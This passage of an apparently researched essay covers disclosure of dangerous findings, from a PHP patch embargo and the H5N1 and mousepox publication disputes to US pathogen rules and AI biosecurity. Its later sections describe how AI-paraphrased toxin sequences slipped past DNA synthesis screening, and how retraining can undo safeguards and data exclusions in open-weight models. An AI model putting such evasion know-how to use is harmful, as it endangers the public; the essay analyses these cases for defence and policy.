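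The PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. By Tuesday evening the video had arguably made details public, but the team judged that waiting for the distributors would protect more people. Chainguard's packages were ready, so releasing them immediately did not harm its own users, but it exposed users of other distributors to the risk that attackers would study the fixed builds and work out the flaw before those users could get the patch.

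It is hard to tell whether anyone was harmed as a result. CrowdSec blocked its first exploit attempt about three hours after Chainguard published the builds, but by then the video had been circulating for more than 14 hours. Either the builds or the video could have helped the attacker. The early release gave Chainguard's users about six extra hours, which would have helped them little if attackers didn't yet have a working exploit.

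Barnes argues that if probing is enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because somebody is always probing. That is a good reason to leave the decision with the maintainers, who know which distributors are ready. Otherwise, any one of 100 organisations can decide for the rest, which is the unilateralist's curse again. But a member with evidence of a real break-in needs a quick answer from the maintainers. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without contacting the PHP team. Both could be true if Lorenc's message went only to other members. An embargo agreement could prevent this confusion by stating who decides, how to reach them at night and what evidence justifies ending the embargo early.

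The maintainers also have options between staying silent and releasing the patch. If attackers had been breaking into servers on Tuesday night, the PHP team could have told operators to take exposed sites offline until the update was ready. That warning would have disrupted the websites, but it would have protected users of every distributor without giving attackers a copy of the fix.

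## How has biology decided what to publish?

Biology has no close equivalent of a software patch. A finding about how to make a virus more dangerous stays true as long as people can catch the virus. Vaccines and drugs take months or years to develop, and then have to be made and distributed worldwide. Protection can also lapse. Countries stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox once the disease disappeared, so most people born since 1980 have never had the vaccine.

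How long a defence takes to arrive can matter as much as how well it works. In the earlier worked example, a three-month wait for an otherwise good patch made immediate publication worse than secrecy, and a new vaccine normally takes longer than that.

Nobody can undo publication, because a journal that retracts a paper can't retrieve the copies. The closest thing to a patch is for a DNA synthesis company to add the dangerous sequence to the list it checks, but that only stops people who need to buy DNA from a company that screens. Biologists have therefore argued mostly about whether to publish the details at all, and much less about how long to wait.

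### Mousepox, the Fink report and the 1918 flu

In 2001 an Australian team published the surprising finding that its genetically altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. The team had been looking for a way to control mouse populations. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so a similar change might let smallpox escape its vaccine.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts the argument that followed. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Critics replied that information about altering smallpox, which kills 30% of the people it infects, could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution said scientists could have predicted the result, so nobody should have attempted the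 work. If that is right, a capable attacker could have predicted it too, and the paper gave away less than its critics feared. Some experts thought the paper had helped by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs.

Journals had no common rule for papers with dangerous findings. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001 raised public worry about bioterrorism, a group of editors and scientists issued a joint statement. They agreed that an editor may ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the potential harm outweighs the benefit to society. They left that judgment to each journal.

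The Fink report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. It also led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board can recommend that a journal publish, change or withhold a paper, but it has no legal power to enforce its advice.

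The board's first major test came in 2005, when American scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which had killed at least 50 million people. The board unanimously supported publication, and the papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature*. But the board saw the papers only shortly before their scheduled publication. The scientists had already made the virus, so the board could influence only how much they told others about it.

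### The H5N1 bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese thought this death rate of 59% was too high because it left out people with few or no symptoms. Even a far lower rate could be alarming, since the 1918 flu killed only about 2.5% of the people it infected. People were protected mainly because H5N1 did not spread easily from person to person.

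In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

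That December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after submission.

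The board also worried, though less at first, that other laboratories would repeat the work and have an accident. In 2003 and 2004, incidents at three laboratories that handled the first SARS virus led to six infections, according to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*.

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details. Sharing them this way would have resembled the private stage of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, with flu laboratories and health agencies in place of the vendor.

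Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with approved researchers. Someone would have had to decide which researchers in which countries qualified, send them the details and make sure the details went no further. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Software coordinators have an easier job, because it is usually obvious which vendor to tell, and the details only have to stay secret until the patch is released. A list of people cleared to read about a flu virus would have to be maintained for years, and new researchers would keep asking to join it.

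A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 ended with a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, with more information about how easily the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the board's decisions and the rules that followed.

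The board's members broadly agreed that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. According to Berns, the failure to find a way of sharing the details without publishing them also influenced the decision. The review worked as intended if the new data decided the matter, but if that failure did, the board backed full publication partly because the option it preferred didn't exist. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

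Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had agreed in January 2012 to stop experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but paused for a year. This gave governments time to write rules for future work, but it came too late to affect two experiments that were already finished. The board had proposed a general system for overseeing such research in 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived.

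### Was the information worth the risk?

Supporters of publication said that health agencies could use the results to recognise a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines against it. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though no single strain had all of them, so the wild virus might already have been evolving the same ability. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the attackers. Publishing the details helps a malicious person, but if they are withheld, fewer people know what to watch for in the wild virus.

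Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought publishing the details had little benefit. A mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another, and health agencies test only a small share of infected birds, often too late to stop an outbreak. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what would have happened if the details had stayed private.

The dispute widened in 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 samples. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess in advance because results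 are often unexpected. That is true of most basic research, but unexpected results can also be harmful, as the mousepox team discovered.

A laboratory that checks bird samples for dangerous strains has to know which mutations to look for, whereas a computer operator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Publication was therefore the simplest way to get the monitoring that supporters wanted. But the laboratories that do this work are a small part of a journal's readership, and the same list of mutations would show an attacker what to aim for.

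### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria make. They said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Researchers normally put the genetic sequence of such a toxin in a public database, but the journal let this team withhold it because it could have helped an attacker acquire the toxin.

Withholding the sequence also kept other laboratories from developing an antitoxin or checking the claim. Some of them later received samples of the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked, so the main reason for secrecy had been wrong. They published this finding in 2016.

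The researchers' caution was still reasonable given what they believed in 2013, but they were wrong to leave such a serious claim untested by others. Giving the material privately to a few qualified laboratories at the start could have settled the question without publishing the sequence, and would have been far easier than the worldwide scheme that failed for H5N1. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary that calls it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Researchers face that temptation whenever they control who else may study their finding.

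In January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta described in the journal *PLOS ONE* how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. They hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox itself. The scientists replied that others had been making smaller viruses from scratch for years, so the possibility was no secret. The press had also reported the work in 2017, so attackers could already have read that it had been done. The remaining choice was whether to publish the methods.

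A committee at *PLOS ONE* reviewed the paper for misuse and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Two other journals had rejected it, possibly for reasons unrelated to misuse. The research fell outside the US rules on federally funded work because a company had paid for it and the team had done it in Canada.

### What US rules require

The US government has tried to move the decision from the journal back to the agency that funds the research. Most of its rules concern "gain-of-function" research. The term can mean any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in this debate it usually means making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Epstein notes that this ambiguity complicated US policy for a decade.

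| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Made agencies review proposals that involved any of 15 pathogens or toxins and any of seven worrying effects |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | Set up a review above the level of the funding agency for research that could create a pandemic pathogen |
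| May 2024 | Combined policy | Covered dual-use and pandemic-pathogen research together, with a start date in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Replaced the 2024 policy and banned federal funding for seven kinds of outcome |

According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the 2024 policy would have sent more studies for special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn little about the risky projects.

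Epstein's more serious criticism is that the 2024 policy left out a principle from the 2013 rules for H5N1 research. Those rules allowed scientists to make a more transmissible virus only if nature could also produce it. Otherwise the experiment itself would be the most likely source of the disease it was supposed to guard against.

President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) stopped the 2024 policy a day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist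 a vaccine. The ban also covers reviving extinct pathogens, so a project like the 1918 flu reconstruction would probably not get federal funding today.

If a proposal might lead to one of these outcomes, an independent government body has to review it, normally within 90 days. Researchers who realise during a project that it may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They and their institutions can lose federal research money for up to five years if they break the rules. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents by AI, is mostly exempt until someone plans to make the result.

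The 2026 policy says little about publication. Researchers must consider information hazards among the serious consequences of their work before they apply for funding, and their plan for reducing risks can include warning a journal before they submit a paper. The policy says only that journals "should consider" special review procedures. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says the policy isn't meant to impede publishing. But a ban on an experiment also prevents anyone from publishing its results, so the policy may withhold more knowledge than the board ever tried to.

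Scientists' main complaint is that they can't tell what the ban covers. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so rules that grew out of fears about pandemic flu fit these projects poorly.

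The new system was not fully working by late 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, is keeping the flagged projects paused until it sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance passed on 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH guidance as something to watch for.

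### The Netherlands and the WHO

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required a licence before he could send it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. An export licence is legally binding, unlike the American board's advice, and the requirement doesn't depend on who paid for the research. But it comes late, when the experiment is over and the researchers are ready to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider export controls inappropriate for biology.

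In a 2022 guidance framework, the WHO asked governments, funders, institutions and publishers to consider misuse at every stage of research, from planning an experiment to publishing it. The framework has no legal force. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, cite it as a reminder that many countries still lack both awareness of the problem and any system for dealing with it. These gaps weaken every national rule, because a researcher in another country can publish what one country withholds.

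### Why the decision usually comes too late

In each case from mousepox to horsepox, scientists had done the experiment before anyone outside the project seriously debated whether to publish the results. By then, refusing to publish can draw attention to the idea, as Bostrom warned. Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the row over his paper made the work famous. Lewis and colleagues add that such disputes reward researchers who want attention. They also point out that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

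Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting before the work starts whether it will produce hazardous information, and then asking how much that information would help each side. An attack usually requires several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish. That piece may be a practical technique rather than the headline result. By this test, the mousepox paper needed a stronger justification than the botulinum sequence did. Lewis and colleagues thought the sequence more likely to lead to a weapon of terror than a global catastrophe, since even states have struggled to spread lethal toxins over large numbers of people. The mousepox result could have been a large part of what someone needed to make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

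The risk of publishing also depends on the likely attackers. If they are numerous and unskilled, many may struggle to make even an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it could help them. Since 2018, AI models have made it easier for unskilled people to get expert help, which strengthens this concern.

No publicly known attack has relied on any of the papers discussed here. This is only mildly reassuring, because biological attacks are rare and the results will still be usable decades from now.

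Journals still differ in how they judge these papers. If one journal refuses a paper on security grounds, the author can send it to another, so the most permissive editor decides for all of them. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Authors can also bypass editors by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Preprint servers check submissions much less thoroughly than journals do, and nobody checks what authors post on their own websites. Stricter rules for journals would therefore mainly restrain authors who are already willing to cooperate. Funders have more influence because they can set conditions before the experiment begins, but private funders can still pay for work that a government won't support.

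## How are AI findings about biology shared?

In October 2023, Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to rewrite ricin, a well-known poison. Two large DNA synthesis companies then ran thousands of the new versions through their sequence screening software, which let them pass. The software's makers could fix this flaw, whereas no vendor could fix what the H5N1 researchers had found.

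### What got past the screening software

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Given a toxic protein, an AI design tool can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence. The new protein may still be toxic, but screening software may miss it because the software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones.

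Jacob Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening tools. He tried 10,000 altered versions of a toxin on it, and almost all passed the screening, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). A larger study in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), followed and covered 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* gives the number of altered versions and the share that the updated software missed.

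| Test | What the team screened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beal's first test | 10,000 altered versions of one toxin, with one tool | Almost none caught |
| Larger study, original software | About 76,000 altered versions of 72 proteins, with four tools | Varied by tool, and some caught hardly any of the versions most likely to work |
| Larger study, updated software | The same set | About 3% missed |

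The team did all of this on computers. It predicted the shape of each altered protein and focused on those whose shapes stayed close to the original. It made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory work would be an important check. But treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

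A team that included Wittmann later ran a similar experiment in the laboratory with harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) say the results suggest that current AI tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software without breaking it. If so, the 3% that got through may include few or no working toxins.

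The same paper tested whether the four updated tools could recognise short pieces of altered sequences. Two did so reliably without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. However, the test used only altered sequences that at least three of the four tools had detected at full length, so it provides little evidence about those the updated tools missed.

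Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to fail if AI tools become able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a protein does might catch these proteins, but no such software was ready for use by July 2026.

### Telling the companies first

Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the first results at the 2023 workshop and advised against distributing them. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and decided to treat the discovery like an unpatched software flaw.

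On Microsoft's research podcast, Wittmann said the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with ricin, and the team spent months checking that the approach worked for other proteins. In July 2024, the team notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and directed its members to the updated software.

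Publication took far longer than the repair. A version with many details removed appeared online in December 2024, 14 months after the discovery, and *Science* published the full paper in October 2025. Wittmann says the team spent at least a year and a half deciding what to include and how to release the paper. Under Project Zero's rules, the details would have come out after 90 days.

The delay did little harm to companies that already had the fix. But screening is voluntary for many suppliers, and those outside the consortium may have heard nothing until the December version appeared. Anyone could have repeated the discovery in the meantime, because the AI tools were public.

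Beal suggested that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told early. But that ability doesn't make someone trustworthy, and a skilled person who had never thought of the experiment would still learn something by hearing about it.

### Who can see the withheld data?

*Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to hold the sensitive material and decide who could have it. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, described three tiers.

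| Tier | What it holds | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First | The altered protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them |
| Second | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | Shows which ones got through |
| Third | The code for the whole process | Lets someone repeat the process on other proteins |

The team decided what to withhold by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. This let the team restore much material that the December 2024 version had left out. Alexanian said some scientists had found even that earlier version more convincing than previous warnings about AI and biology, because those warnings contained so little data.

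Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. People without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the scheme allows for declassification when the risks subside, but gives no date for this and no test of whether they have subsided. The tiers may not become safer in the order they are ranked. A record of what the 2023 software missed should become less dangerous as companies stop using that software, while the code could become more useful to an attacker as AI design tools improve.

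The H5N1 plan failed in 2012 partly because no agency would agree to vet readers. In this case IBBIS agreed to do it, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. The job was also easier than it would have been for H5N1, because the companies had already installed a fix and didn't need the withheld data to protect themselves.

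There is little public evidence of how the scheme has worked since. Wittmann and colleagues also placed the data from their 2026 paper with IBBIS, but they are much the same team that used the scheme the first time. IBBIS doesn't appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it has refused or how long decisions take. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is too strict or too lenient.

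### Withheld molecules, an early warning and missing data

In 2022 another team reported using a drug-design model to generate toxic molecules. The model generated 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and previously unknown molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team published the result as a warning but withheld the chemical structures and did not synthesize any of the molecules.

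Withholding the structures kept a list of candidate molecules from people who couldn't have produced one. It couldn't stop a chemist with a similar model from repeating the work, and readers could learn from the paper how little time that would take. Defenders could learn about the problem without seeing the structures, but they didn't get a specific fix.

The December 2024 warning about mirror life disclosed far more. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Science*, 38 scientists warned that it might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the warning. They thought nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade and wanted researchers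 not to try.

A private report would have achieved little, because there was no vendor to receive it. The warning had to reach any scientist who might work towards a mirror cell and any organisation that might pay for the work. It also came before the experiment, when funders could still prevent it, whereas the arguments over mousepox and H5N1 came after the experiments had been done.

Publishing drew attention to a danger few people had considered, and Bostrom warned that drawing such attention could itself be hazardous. But the finding was of little immediate use to an attacker if the technology really was a decade away. The case for openness would be much weaker if a small laboratory could create the danger within months.

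Some developers have tried to prevent a dangerous ability by leaving data out of a model's training. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data for their whole-genome model. Evo 2 was then poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

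Further training partly removed that weakness. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. The model got better at predicting sequences it hadn't been trained on and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

The experiment shows that the exclusion is only a partial safeguard for an open-weight model, since users can retrain the model on what the developers left out. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to let users retrain it. The experiment compared the retrained model only with the released one, so it doesn't show that retraining restored everything the exclusion had removed, or that the model could design a working virus.

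### Proposals to control data and models

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting a small share of new pathogen data before anyone trains a model on it. They sort the data into five levels.

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
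| 2 | Traits that matter for animal pandemics, such as which species a virus can infect | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how they spread or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure computing system |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Advance screening of users, in a secure computing system |

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*, calls for limits on a narrow set of pathogen data. It proposes secure systems in which researchers would send their code to the data, and only checked results would leave. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal.

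Both proposals build on a statement that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a 2025 conference. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan would restrict only new data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argues that removing data already online would probably be futile, and that most of the data future models need doesn't exist yet.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies a similar idea to the models. Only tools with very little potential for misuse would be open for anyone to download. Developers would check who uses the riskier ones. The checks could be lighter for people who use a tool through the developer's servers, because the developer can monitor them and keep the safeguards on.

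Anyone can use an online version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the full model. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting the identity checks that banks use against money laundering, and says that earlier suggestions of this kind rarely went beyond a sentence.

### Who would bear the cost?

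The controls would slow honest researchers. Biohub, which provides biological AI models, says on its *Request for Research Access* form that approval to work with restricted sequences may take up to 30 days. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of its decisions arbitrary.

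Delays matter most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the five-level scheme to the early days of the pandemic. If cases doubled every five days, they would grow 64-fold during a 30-day review. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That would have helped once officials recognised the outbreak, but researchers preparing beforehand would still have needed permission to use data on related viruses.

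Access could also be unequal. A committee can check a well-known university more easily than a small laboratory in a country it knows little about, and secure computing is expensive. Carter and Butchello want criteria that legitimate users in varied circumstances can meet, and argue that online access can reach people who lack the computers to run a model. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build the secure systems. These measures would help with cost, but someone else would still decide whether a foreign scientist was trustworthy.

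Control is weakest once a model is public, because users can remove built-in safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of 1,196 biological AI models. Many of the others may be harmless enough not to need them. But a strict rule for new models would have limited effect if a capable older one remained available.

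Restricting data avoids some of this problem, since producing biological data takes money and laboratory skill. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes a model needs sensitive data to gain a sensitive ability. If models can learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary data, its levels will be set in the wrong places. Any country with major laboratories could also undercut the scheme by publishing data that others restrict.

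### Does biology lack the channels that software has?

Hersman writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that government and industry have an established way to share information about cyber risks but not about biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) had already asked the US government to set up a forum for sharing information about biological risks.

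The claim is too broad, because competing DNA synthesis companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have shared screening practices since about 2010. In 2025 the consortium set up a separate body to maintain a common list of dangerous sequences. When Horvitz's team had a fix, the team could reach much of the industry through one group, which was simpler than the task the PHP team faced.

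Still, the team relied heavily on personal contacts. Horvitz reached the White House through earlier work with its science office. He reached Twist Bioscience, one of the two companies in the first test, through its chief executive. A graduate student with the same discovery might not have known whom to call, whereas a software researcher can go to CERT/CC. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help AI developers warn the people who need to respond before a paper comes out, but this arrangement is much newer and less tested than CERT/CC.

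Belonging to a channel for sharing findings doesn't guarantee that a supplier screens its customers well. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, shipped parts of the 1918 flu virus's genome to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Better warnings about AI won't fix weak checks on customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

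Part of the difference is that biological attacks are rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. Software companies see attacks constantly, so they have a reason to share information and plenty to share. Biologists have to build their channels for attacks that may never happen, and they get few chances to find out whether the channels work.

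The law can also discourage sharing. Hersman notes that a company could face penalties under export controls for passing on weapons-related findings, so staying silent is safer. Hersman proposes a US centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies could exchange such information, with legal protection for those who report in good faith. The centre could handle secrets that IBBIS can't. But access to classified material there would be mostly limited to US citizens with security clearance, so it would be a poor way to warn a DNA company in another country.

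## Can defenders be given a capability before attackers?

Defenders who have been warned that an attack is possible still have to find out where they are exposed. An AI company whose model is good at finding software flaws can also let defenders use it before attackers have one like it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026. How much this early access protects people depends on how long attackers take to get a similar model and how much defenders fix before then.

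### Lending a model without handing it over

*Structured access*, a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, describes how a developer can let people use an AI model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may send it requests and which requests it will answer. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool, which people can use without possessing it, whereas debates about publishing AI research had mostly treated models as information to be either released or kept secret. Structured access works only if users can't copy the model or remove its limits.

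| | Publish the model | Structured access | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders who can use it | All of them | Those the developer approves | Only the developer |
| How attackers could use it | By downloading it | By getting an account or stealing the model | By stealing the model |
| Can the developer detect misuse? | No, once people run their own copies | Yes, by monitoring requests | There are no outside users |
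| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes | There is nothing to withdraw |

Monitoring may also deter attackers. Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used hosted models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the provider kept logs. An open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer removes that risk.

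Defenders also give up some privacy and control under structured access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't change or discontinue it. A company that uses a hosted model to search its code has to trust the provider with that code and with any flaws the model finds.

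### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried to gain time in 2019 by delaying publication of the full GPT-2 model. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. During that period, it gave some outside researchers early access so they could study misuse and ways to detect text generated by the model. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

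OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 showed that a lab could release a model in steps and use the time for research. It also showed that the delay can be short, since two students built their own version before OpenAI finished. It didn't show that the delay prevented harm. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, or perhaps it wasn't good enough to help them. Defenders also had little to repair while they waited, because the worry was fake reviews and news. They could do much more with a head start on a model that finds software flaws, because they could repair the flaws.

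### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* lists Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the organisations given access through Project Glasswing.

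Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published that May, reports about 50 partners. The initial partners build or maintain software that the internet and other essential services rely on. Most of them each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

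Mozilla's results are the clearest example of defenders getting a head start. While the public had no access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The comparison may overstate Mythos Preview's advantage, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. But Mozilla both writes and distributes Firefox, so it could get the fixes to users without waiting for another organisation.

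Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use the company's models without certain safeguards against misuse, for work such as looking for vulnerabilities or attacking a system with its owner's permission. Unlike Glasswing, which restricts who can use a powerful model, this programme relaxes the rules for people who can show that their work is legitimate. Anthropic doesn't explain in its update how it checks those people.

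### OpenAI's programmes

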